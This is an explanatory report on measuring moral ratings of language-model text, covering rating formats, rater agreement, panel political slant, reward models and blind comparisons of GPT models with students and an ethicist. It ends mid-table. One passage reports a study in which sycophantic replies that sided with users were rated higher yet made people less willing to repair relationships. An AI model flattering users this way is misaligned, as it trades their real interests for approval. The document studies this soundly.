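# Moral Ratings of Language-Model Text: How They Are Measured, and How Rater and Training-Data Slant Affect Them

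## What is being rated, on what scale, and by whom

A moral rating of language-model text is a score or choice by which a rater judges the text, the verdict it gives or its author on a moral quality such as fairness, virtue or harm. Language models are programs that learn to continue a passage from very large amounts of writing, and chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these services what to do about friends, parents and employers. Researchers collect ratings of the answers to compare them with what people write and to check whether the answers lean to one political side, and developers use ratings to train the next model. Most raters are paid participants on survey websites, though some studies now also use language models.

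### One answer and the questions about it

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, write replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user is burned out and behind on a presentation for Monday, and must decide whether to stay home and prepare or go to the 30th birthday party of their best friend, Maya, who is anxious about it. One reply recommends going because "close friendship asks you to stand beside her when it matters" and because turning up would honour the care Maya has shown in the past.

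Researchers can ask raters whether going to the party is the right decision, whether the reasons are good, and whether the writer seems a good person. They can also ask whether the reply would help somebody who has to decide tonight, whether it could do harm, such as by pushing an exhausted person further, and whether it leans left or right. This reply hardly leans either way, but one about abortion or taxes might. A rater who would stay at home may still find the reasons kind and well put, and one who would go may find them preachy.

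Park and colleagues separated the verdict from the reasons for it. For each dilemma, GPT-5.5 wrote four replies, so that either decision could rest on either of two values. One reply advises going to a party because reliable people build strong reputations; another advises staying at home because a depleted guest is no use to a friend. The 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared three advisors: one matched their values in both decision and reasons, one in the decision only, and one in the reasons only. They said they would consult the advisor with their reasons but the opposite decision 40 per cent of the time, the full match 31 per cent, and the one matching only their decision 29 per cent. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants who chose the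 reasons-only advisor may have agreed with its decision too. Even so, agreement with the verdict seems a poor measure of how good the advice is.

The quality of the reasons can be rated in several ways, and the top-rated model can depend on which one a study uses. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked 590 people five questions about answers that language models and members of the public gave to twelve published dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest lead over the human answers on picking out the morally relevant features of a case. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 had a significant lead on drawing the reasons together into a clear conclusion. DeepSeek's V3 scored highest on noticing what further information would help.

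People can also rate the same reply as both warm and harmful. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings on five qualities for replies from a small 2023 model without safety filtering. Of the replies that participants rated emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 per cent toxic and 33.5 per cent stereotypically biased.

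Ratings of usefulness and quality can also mislead, because readers may like advice that does them no good. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that readers found GPT-4's ethical advice highly useful, but this doesn't show that the advice was right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts. Participants gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side, but those replies made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by roughly 28, 21 and 10 per cent in the three experiments. Ranking the replies by rated quality would therefore have favoured those with the morally worse influence.

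A headline that calls a model "more moral" than people could rest on any of these questions, so the wording of the item matters more than the headline. Some studies ask the questions separately. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked which responder was more virtuous and, as a separate item, which response the reader agreed with. One answer may still influence the next when the same person answers several items in a row about the same text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, reports that scores for different qualities correlate less when raters judge each quality in a separate task, which costs more.

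### Formats and what each loses

The most common format is the Likert scale, a short row of ordered options that often runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports its use in 82 of 147 studies of generated text. Researchers usually code the options as 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 and average them, which assumes equal steps. But a rater may not see the step from "neutral" to "agree" as the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". The numbers printed beside the options can also affect ratings. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) recounts earlier survey experiments in which people used the lower half of a scale less often when its labels ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, even though the words at both ends were the same. Raters also tend to avoid the extremes. A yes-or-no scale prevents this but doesn't record intensity.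 When Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings, five-point ratings reduced toxic output about 22 per cent more than binary ones.

A slider lets the rater mark any point on a line, usually from 0 to 100, but the extra precision may be noise. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated raters using scales of 2 to 100 points. When a rater's error stayed the same whatever the number of points, reliability rose with more points and then levelled off. When error grew with the number of points, which they think is more realistic, reliability peaked at some moderate number, and a slider did much worse than a Likert scale. *Baby Bear* (2024), however, found a single slider the most efficient format for labelling the sentiment of reviews. Both results can hold, since people may be able to rate a review's sentiment quite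 finely, but it is more doubtful that they can tell a 62 from a 67 when rating virtue.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts and picks one. This is often easier than scoring each text. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites earlier work on machine translation in which raters took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked. To turn the choices into scores, researchers commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to set the odds that raters prefer one to the other. In the study by Kilov and colleagues, GPT-4o led human answers by 0.33 on this scale (in log-odds) for spotting morally relevant features. This lead is statistically clear but fairly narrow, equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of comparisons. Pairwise choices don't show whether both answers were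 good or both were bad, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Researchers must also decide whether to offer a "no preference" option. Without one, raters who see no difference have to choose anyway. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time it was available, but when they removed it, a ranking of countries appeared. People are unlikely to behave so uniformly, but a forced choice can also make their indifference look like conviction.

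When raters can declare a draw, their choice to do so may reflect the question more than the two models being compared. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) studied public "arena" websites, where visitors compare two anonymous models, and found that 30 to 40 per cent of the contests it examined were draws. Draws were disproportionately common on very easy questions and on questions with an objective answer. Leaving draws out of the updates to the models' scores improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3 per cent.

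Scores from one format do not always agree with scores from another. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same kind of model output were inconsistent, whether they came from people or from a model, and that the choice of format changed how far one system appeared to lead another.

### Who the raters are

The raters in these studies are rarely a cross-section of any country. Kilov and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In their first experiment, 38 per cent of raters lived in the United States and 31 per cent in Canada; in the second, 73 per cent lived in Britain. Their breakdown of the raters covers gender, age, country, religion and education but not politics, so a reader cannot tell which way the raters leaned politically. Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and aimed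 for a balance of political views, gender, age and ethnicity.

Models often do part of the rating. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check whether each reply expressed the intended decision and value, then gave the replies that passed to 42 human annotators. The annotators identified the recommended decision in 98 per cent of cases and usually identified the value too. But when they compared two replies that made the same recommendation for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 out of 5. Raters may see little difference between lines of reasoning that a study's designers think are obviously distinct.

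### What agreement between raters means

When several people rate the same texts, researchers report how far they agree. The plain percentage of matching answers flatters them, since raters who answer at random will sometimes coincide. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) gives the formula:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

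An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that alpha can also handle missing ratings and different kinds of scale.

Alpha can be low even when raters agree on most replies, if nearly every reply gets the same label. Suppose raters sort replies into "harmful" and "harmless", use each label half the time, and disagree on 30 per cent of replies. Chance alone would produce disagreement on 50 per cent, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50, or 0.4. If 90 per cent of all labels were "harmless" instead, chance would produce disagreement on only 18 per cent. Raters who agreed on 85 per cent of replies, and so disagreed on 15 per cent, would then get an alpha of 1 − 0.15/0.18, or about 0.17.

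*krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a software package for Krippendorff's alpha, follows custom in calling values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair" and values above 0.8 "near-perfect", but cautions that the right threshold depends on the context. Ali and colleagues found alphas of 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity within groups who shared a gender, an ethnicity or a political orientation, so even raters with the same political orientation disagreed considerably.

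Alpha may be low because the raters are careless, because the question is so vague that each of them answers a slightly different one, or because they understand it and disagree about morals. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) adds ambiguous items as another possible cause, and points out that high agreement is not the goal when a task asks for opinions. Alpha alone cannot separate these causes, but attention checks and repeated items expose careless raters, and clearer wording should raise agreement if the question was vague.

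Comparing two questions within one group of raters also helps show why raters disagree. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Their agreement on what would benefit the person in the story was 0.92 by Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that also corrects for chance. Their agreement on which action was preferable was only about 0.32 to 0.36. Careless raters would have had low agreement on both questions. The vagueness of "preferable" may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the moral difficulty of the cases.

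### A simple model of a rating

Psychologists who study measurement often split a score into parts. For moral ratings four parts are enough:

rating = quality of text + severity of rater + rater-by-text interaction + noise

Severity is a rater's tendency to score every text higher or lower than other raters do, with positive values here meaning higher scores. The rater-by-text interaction is the part of a score that depends on which rater reads which text, for instance when a rater favors texts from their own political side. Noise covers slips, moods and misreadings.

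If one rater scores both text A and text B, subtracting one score from the other removes the rater's severity, which is in both scores. The interaction remains because it differs between the texts. Averaging over many raters shrinks the noise towards zero but leaves the average interaction, which depends on who is on the panel.

In a hypothetical example on a scale from 1 to 7, liberals give text A a 5 and text B a 4, and conservatives give A a 4 and B a 5.

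| Hypothetical raters | Text A | Text B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Conservatives | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Panel of 70% liberals, 30% conservatives | 4.7 | 4.3 | +0.4 |
| Balanced panel | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 70/30 panel, with one point added to every conservative score | 5.0 | 4.6 | +0.4 |

The 70/30 panel puts text A ahead by 0.4, while a balanced panel finds a tie, even though no individual has changed their ratings. Adding a point of severity to every conservative score raises both texts' averages on the 70/30 panel by 0.3 and leaves the gap unchanged. A 70/30 panel of ten thousand people would still report a gap of 0.4, but with a much smaller margin of error and so more unearned confidence. The arithmetic can't determine which panel is right, because the model defines "quality" as an average over a reference group, and somebody has to choose whether that group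 is an even split, the electorate or a product's users.

Differences in severity cancel only if the scale has room at the top and every rater sees both texts. On a five-point scale, the conservatives' extra point could not raise their 5 for text B, so the averages would be 5.0 and 4.3 and the gap would grow to 0.7. When the texts have different readers, severity alone can create a gap. If all liberals score two equally good texts 4 and all conservatives score them 5, a text whose readers are 70 per cent liberal averages 4.3, and one whose readers are 70 per cent conservative averages 4.7.

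Raters' severity does change in practice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, the best-known of the arena websites. Voters could prefer either answer, call a tie or declare both bad, and the analysis kept only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose within the same voters over time. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is the pattern that the model of rater severity predicts, although these voters judged answers in general rather than their morality, and their standards shifted over time, whereas the example has a fixed difference between camps.

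Pairwise comparison misses the same problem as the scores, since it removes differences in rater severity but keeps the interaction between rater and text. In the hypothetical panel, text A would win 70 per cent of the votes. A low alpha would not identify the problem either. In a large balanced panel, alpha for these two texts is 0, the same as random clicking would produce, although it is 1 within either camp. Only a breakdown of the ratings by the raters' politics would show that they had split along political lines.

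### How ratings enter the making of a model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and slant can enter at each. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and slant can come from what the developer gathers and filters out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Slant can come from the people who write the examples, the models that sometimes write them instead, and the developer's instructions. Preference tuning then trains the model to produce the kind of answer that raters preferred. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how well raters would like a new answer, and then adjusts the chat model to get higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and learns from pairs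 of preferred and rejected answers. At this stage slant can come from the choice of raters, the question they answer, and how the developer combines ratings that disagree. Some developers rely partly on a written list of principles in place of raters, which gives much of the choice to whoever writes the list.

Ali and colleagues point out that most such methods assume a single reward model can represent everyone's preferences. A standard reward model gives each text one score and, like the Bradley–Terry model, uses the difference between two scores to predict the odds that a rater prefers one text to the other. In the panel example, if 70 per cent of raters choose text A, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85 in favour of A; with a balanced panel it is zero. The formula has no term for the interaction, so the reward model scores the majority's taste as quality.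 The chat model then learns to write more like text A for everyone, including people who preferred text B.

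## Blind comparisons of moral judgements written by models and by people

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser looked for a way to tell whether a machine had become a moral agent. People disagree about ethical standards, so there is no agreed set of right answers to test a machine against. Alan Turing had avoided a similar problem with intelligence in 1950 by proposing a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a computer. The computer passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. Allen and his colleagues considered a version of this test that limited the conversation to morality.

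If the interrogator has to guess the author, a machine that always behaved better than a person would fail, because its better behaviour would make it easy to recognise. The three philosophers therefore proposed the comparative moral Turing test. The interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with every clue to the agent's identity removed, and says whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes unless the interrogator judges it the less moral of the two.

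Passing a moral Turing test means little if the people in the comparison behave badly. Allen and his colleagues recognised this problem too, since people often act in ways that nobody would accept from a machine. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that these tests examine only what an agent says about morality or descriptions of what it did, never the action itself. Somebody can correctly say that helping people in need is right and never help anyone. How much this matters depends on the machine's job. When a chatbot gives advice, the text is all it does for the user, so rating the text is reasonable. We learn much less from ratings of text when a program makes payments or sends emails on somebody's behalf.

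### GPT-4 against a class of undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues adapted the comparative test to written moral explanations, using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Participants rated GPT-4's texts above human ones, as the researchers had predicted when they preregistered the study. The researchers had also predicted that participants would be unable to tell which texts came from the computer, but this prediction was wrong.

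The researchers started with ten short scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule. Five involve a moral rule, such as when a man shoots a dog or sets a fire, and five involve a social convention, such as when a man wears a skirt to the office or somebody eats with their fingers in a restaurant. For each scenario, a writer had to explain in a few sentences why the act was or was not wrong.

The human texts came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course. Two trained raters picked the best student answer to each scenario. They looked for at least 150 characters, an answer to the question and at least one moral reason, and they also scored each answer for general quality and for how much they agreed with it. GPT-4's answers were originally much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters and kept its first answer to each scenario. Its final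 texts were still a quarter longer on average, at 405 characters against 324. The researchers corrected grammar in both sets and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

Comparing GPT-4's first attempt with the best of 68 student answers puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The effect of the agreement criterion is harder to assess, because which human texts the participants saw depended on two people's moral views. The criterion helped the students if those views were fairly typical, but otherwise it may have removed answers that many participants would have liked.

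One pair of answers is about a man who follows a passer-by into an alley and holds him at gunpoint, hoping to get money for drugs. The student wrote that "he robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". In GPT-4's answer, the act is "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", and spending the money on drugs continues a cycle of addiction and harm. Both answers condemn the robbery, so a participant who preferred one was comparing their reasons and wording.

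The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific to match the adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 363 people who consented, 64 did not complete the survey, which leaves the 299 in the abstract. Another 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, so the analysis covers 286. Each participant read all ten pairs side by side and answered ten questions about each pair, choosing response A, response B or "no preference". The researchers had not told them that a computer wrote any of the texts.

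### How large the lead was

For each question, the researchers scored each choice of GPT-4 as +1, each choice of the student as −1 and each "no preference" as 0. (The published figures have the opposite sign.) A participant's total over the ten pairs could run from −10 to +10. Dividing the average total by ten gives GPT-4's net lead, the share of choices that went to GPT-4 minus the share that went to the student. The average for "more morally virtuous" was 1.17, a net lead of about 12 percentage points. That would be a split of 56 to 44 with no ties, or 36 to 24 if participants had no preference 40 per cent of the time.

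| Question, worded so that a lead favours GPT-4 | Mean out of 10 | Net lead per pair (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 | 30 |
| More rational | 2.40 | 24 |
| Agree with it more | 2.10 | 21 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 | 15 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 | 12 |
| Fairer | 1.12 | 11 |
| A better person | 1.08 | 11 |
| Less emotional | 0.34 | 3, not significant |
| Less biased | 0.21 | 2, not significant |
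| More compassionate | −0.01 | 0, not significant |

The article gives the mean bias as −21, which is impossible on a scale that ends at −10. This report uses −0.21 instead, which fits the reported test result.

Participants were much more impressed by GPT-4's intellect than by its character. Its leads on intelligence and rationality were at least twice its leads on virtue, fairness and being a better person, and it had no lead on compassion. The tie on compassion is fairly precise, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points either way for 286 participants, but that margin accounts only for the choice of participants and not for the choice of scenarios.

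Participants who favoured GPT-4 on one quality also tended to favour it on others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people, was 0.82 for the ten questions. Some of GPT-4's lead on virtue may therefore come from the impression that the writer was clever. The researchers had planned to average the ten answers into one quality score if alpha passed 0.80. That score is only partly a moral rating, because it gives intelligence and rationality the same weight as virtue and fairness.

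On that combined score the median lead was 1.40, or 14 points per pair. This margin is modest, but Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = 0.64) because this kind of r measures how consistently people lean the same way. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks participants' scores by distance from zero and checks whether the high ranks fall mostly on one side. Dividing the test's z-score of 10.88 by the square root of 286 gives 0.64. If every participant had favoured GPT-4 by exactly one pair in ten, r would be 1, the maximum, with a lead of only 10 points. Each combined score also pools a hundred choices, which reduces the effect of slips and makes a mild preference easy to detect. For virtue alone, the same calculation gives an r of 0.46.

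Most participants favoured GPT-4, but usually only slightly. On virtue, the standard deviation was 2.36, twice the mean, so some participants must have rated the two equally or preferred the students.

GPT-4's median lead per pair was about 18 points for the moral scenarios and about 8 for the conventional ones. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given more impartial and nuanced justifications in the moral cases. The moral scenarios also described acts that hardly anybody would defend, so participants had little reason to reject either text for its verdict, and the quality of the explanation could count for more.

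GPT-4 passed under the rule set by Allen and his colleagues, which requires only that a machine not come out worse than people. Aharoni and colleagues caution that criminal psychopaths can also make the usual distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, as GPT-4 did. They see a further resemblance in GPT-4's scores, which were high for rationality but no higher than people's for compassion. They worry that people who find a chatbot's moral writing virtuous and trustworthy may act on bad advice from it.

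### Recognising the computer afterwards

After the ratings, the researchers asked participants who they thought had written the texts. Participants could choose high-school students, undergraduates or graduate students in philosophy, or type in another source. 153 chose undergraduates, and only seven typed in a computer. Seven is probably a minimum, since participants with only a vague suspicion may not have typed it in, but the responses suggest that most of the ratings were blind in practice, as intended.

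The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one text in every pair and showed them the pairs again. Participants now identified the chatbot's text about 71 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of them were right on more than half the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 82 per cent for a scenario about trying on a shirt in a shop to 58 per cent for the fire, the only scenario on which participants as a group did not clearly beat chance.

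When the researchers asked what distinguished the computer's answers, 70 per cent of participants ticked word choice, 70 per cent length, 58 per cent emotionality and 48 per cent rationality. The researchers suggest that the quality of the answers may also have been a clue, the problem that led Allen and his colleagues to drop guessing as a test. But participants chose these explanations after learning that a computer was involved, and people are often poor at reporting why they made a choice.

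These participants seldom used chatbots, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale of how much they had talked to one in the past month. People who read chatbot answers every day might recognise one at a glance, in which case hiding the author would achieve little. A repeat of the study with today's public would need to measure suspicion about authorship more closely than a write-in box can.

The participants also said they were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice (2.4 out of 5) and doubted that a computer could ever surpass people in moral intelligence (2.6), even though they had just preferred a computer's moral explanations to a student's on most of the questions. General attitudes to AI are evidently a poor predictor of how people will rate a text when they don't know its source.

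### The politics of the panel

Aharoni and colleagues recorded raters' political ideology and found no significant association with accuracy at identifying the computer (p = 0.07). They did not report testing whether ideology was related to the quality ratings. Even with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the computer's 12-point lead on virtue could therefore be the average of a 24-point lead among liberals and no lead among conservatives.

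It isn't even clear which way the panel leaned. The article describes a slight preference for liberalism over conservatism, but the mean it gives, 0.88, is on the conservative side of a scale from −3 ("extremely liberal") to +3 ("extremely conservative"). Either the scale labels or the description of the sample must be the wrong way round. The contradiction appears in both the preprint that Aharoni and colleagues posted in March 2024 and the version published that April. The data are on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, so somebody could check this and run the missing analysis.

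Politics probably made little difference to most of these ratings, because American liberals and conservatives do not disagree much about armed robbery or eating in the boss's office. The scenario about a man who wears a skirt to work is the most likely exception. The researchers warn that GPT-4's training data may over-represent dominant Western political ideologies. Scenarios about abortion or immigration would be a harder test, and a pooled average of their ratings would be more likely to mislead.

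### GPT-4o against a newspaper's ethicist

An obvious criticism of the GPT-4 result is that first-year philosophy answers are a weak comparison. Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and three colleagues published two other comparisons in 2025. In one, participants rated a GPT model's moral writing above that of a sample of Americans. The other was much more demanding and compared a GPT model with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist".

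For the comparison with Appiah, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance. The researchers concluded that the model had passed a comparative moral Turing test. As in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, it did less well at passing for human, since participants in both of Dillion's studies often identified the AI's text.

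This is stronger evidence than a win over undergraduates, because Appiah is an expert who writes for the public and fifty dilemmas cover much more ground than ten. Readers' letters to an advice column are also closer than an armed robbery scenario to what people take to a chatbot. But the raters were members of the public recruited online. Scientific American quotes the preprint's larger claim, that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The magazine also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks such studies should be treated with caution when the questions are so difficult. Hard dilemmas have no agreed solution that could be used to check whether the more popular advice is also better.

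"Outperforms" gives the direction of the model's lead but not its size. Zhu and Lazar (2026) summarise the same work more mildly in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, writing that the model can "rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise". A pooled rating from 900 people also does not show whether the liberals and conservatives among them agreed.

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, had earlier compared GPT-4's advice with that of the same columnist, Appiah, on dilemmas from his column. The raters were people recruited online, MBA students at the Wharton business school, and a panel of academics and clergy with experience of ethical decisions. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes their finding of "no significant difference in the perceived value of the advice". In later work by the same group,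 readers who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice on 53.7 per cent of dilemmas, also close to even (*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*).

The two results against Appiah are compatible. Dillion and her colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later model than Terwiesch and Meincke's GPT-4. Terwiesch and Meincke asked how useful the advice was, whereas Dillion and her colleagues asked how moral, thoughtful and correct it was, and a reader can find two pieces of advice equally useful while thinking better of one writer. A real difference can also fail to reach significance, especially if it is only a few points. Together, the studies suggest that readers rated GPT-4 and GPT-4o at least roughly level with a professional, and GPT-4o clearly ahead on some moral questions.

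### Does style drive the lead?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the GPT-4 study, appeared in the same journal, *Scientific Reports*, on 7 November 2025. Its title attributes the higher moral ratings of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), more to style than to the content of its writing. The abstract describes the original design and the ratings for virtue, trustworthiness and intelligence, but includes no measurement of style. The original results allow a partial check on the title's claim.

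Writing style may have contributed to the models' higher ratings. GPT-4's texts were longer, and participants named word choice and length more often than anything else when explaining how they had spotted the computer. GPT-4's largest leads were on intelligence and rationality, where formal, well-organised prose would be expected to help most. In Dillion's work, too, The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could partly explain its higher ratings.

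Other results fit less well with the idea that GPT-4's distinctive manner produced its lead. If it did, the lead should be largest where the manner is easiest to notice. Participants were slightly better at recognising GPT-4 on the conventional scenarios (about 73 per cent, against 70 on the moral ones), yet its lead there was less than half as large. This is weak evidence, because the difference in recognition is small and readers may also recognise a computer by the reasons it gives. Still, it suggests that something about the moral cases contributed to the preference.

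Style and substance are also hard to separate in these texts. In the robbery example, GPT-4 mentions a right to safety and personal autonomy, and the student mentions a hard-working victim. The appeal to rights is a different reason for condemning the robbery, one that would apply equally to a victim who did not work hard, but a reader might treat it as formal phrasing. Aharoni and colleagues similarly say that people may use word choice to infer what a message means and hence how good it is.

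Counting stylistic features in the ten pairs and correlating them with the ratings could not establish whether style explains GPT-4's lead. With ten pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to reach the usual threshold of significance, and adding raters does not add pairs. A more direct test would rewrite the students' answers in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's answers in the students' style, check that each version kept its original reasons, and collect new blind ratings. These would show how much of the lead comes from style, to which the title attributes it, and how much comes from the reasons. The evidence from the original study supports a weaker claim, that style probably accounts for some of GPT-4's lead.

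### Newer models and a different contest

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by the end of 2026, and even recent papers may use older ones. *A moral Turing test*, published in 2026, used texts from two versions of GPT-3.5. The comparison by Kilov and colleagues used models from around 2024. Zhu and Lazar say its positive results hold under favourable conditions, and they list it among studies in which morally irrelevant details could shift a model's judgement. Most scenarios in blind comparisons are short and tidy, so they seldom test for this weakness. The eight-dilemma study by Park and colleagues used GPT-5.5, but it compared the model's replies with one another and had no human baseline.

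Zhu and Lazar compared models from 2026 with professional philosophers, but used a model as the judge instead of human raters. They reused MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, a philosopher had written a rubric, a list of points that a good analysis should cover, weighted by importance. Models wrote open-ended analyses, and the judge marked each point as present or absent. Even leading models covered only around 60 to 75 per cent of the rubric.

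Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists (rubrics) while the models had written essays, and nobody fits every relevant consideration into one essay. They asked the models to write rubrics too, for 100 of the dilemmas, and had the same judge, an OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-120B, count how many of the philosophers' points the models' rubrics included.

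| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its rubric (%) | Score for its open-ended answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |

The change of task raised every score but nearly erased the differences between models. Two small, old models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Another possibility is that the scores are inflated, since a broadly worded item such as "considers everyone affected" might earn credit for several specific points. Scoring one philosopher's rubric against another's would help interpret these results. If philosophers cover only 85 per cent of each other's points, the models already match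 them on this measure.

The models' rubrics also contained points that the philosophers' lacked. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in a model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the philosopher's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They picked dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add, which favours the philosophers. But GPT-5.4, which judged which points were unique, was also one of the models compared, and it had the highest ratio, at 4.44. A point counted only if an automatic comparison of wording also found it unique, which limits any bias but doesn't rule it out. Longer rubrics are also more likely to contain unique points, and a unique point isn't always important.

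Zhu and Lazar judged that 44 per cent of the philosophers' rubrics failed the benchmark's requirement that rubrics be general enough to allow for different good answers. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply, the models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points. Much of the apparent gap between models and experts therefore came from how the experts had written the rubrics.

These results don't show how readers would rate the texts, because no person compared them blind. In a blind comparison, readers would see a finished answer, not a list of considerations. The three large models scored 10 to 18 points above the small ones on open-ended answers, although the two groups' rubrics were about equally complete. Zhu and Lazar treat the two tasks as tests of different abilities, because writing a rubric draws on what a model knows about a case, while an open-ended answer also requires the model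 to organise that knowledge into a sound and reasonable argument.

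## How belief about the author changes the rating

Outside research, almost everyone who judges a chatbot's moral advice knows that a machine wrote it, and this may change their judgment. To measure how much, researchers need to separate three quantities that are easy to confuse.

The authorship effect is the difference between ratings of model text and human text when readers have the same amount of information about the source of each, which the blind comparisons above measure. The label effect is the difference in ratings of the same text when researchers tell some readers who wrote it and others something else or nothing. The guess gap is the difference between ratings of text that readers believe a model wrote and text they believe a person wrote, whoever actually wrote it. Researchers can control which text readers see and its label, but not what readers guess, so the guess gap is much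 harder to interpret.

### Agreeing with a model while distrusting machines

Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri measured the authorship effect and the guess gap in *A moral Turing test*, which appeared in August 2026. They used 60 short scenarios standard in moral psychology. Some have no moral content, such as deciding whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The moral scenarios involve either indirect ("impersonal") harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, or direct ("personal") harm, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) answered each scenario with a yes or no and a reason.

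In early 2024, 230 other people, 90 per cent of them in Britain, each rated about 45 of these answers. For each answer, they said whether a person or an AI had written it and whether they agreed with its verdict and with its reason. The researchers averaged the two agreement ratings into a single score. Participants knew that they would see answers from both sources and earned a small bonus for each correct guess. Unlike the readers in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, they were trying to identify the AI's answers from the start.

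Participants identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time when the model was davinci-002 and 71 per cent when it was the newer davinci-003, perhaps because davinci-003 was more pedantic and tended to repeat the wording of the question. They agreed more with people's answers to the non-moral scenarios and more with the models' answers to the personal dilemmas, with no significant difference on the impersonal ones. But in all three kinds of scenario, they agreed less with answers they guessed were from an AI.

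These results look contradictory, but both can be true of the same ratings. In this invented example, readers guess the source correctly 70 per cent of the time:

| Invented example: answers that readers agreed with | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "person" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
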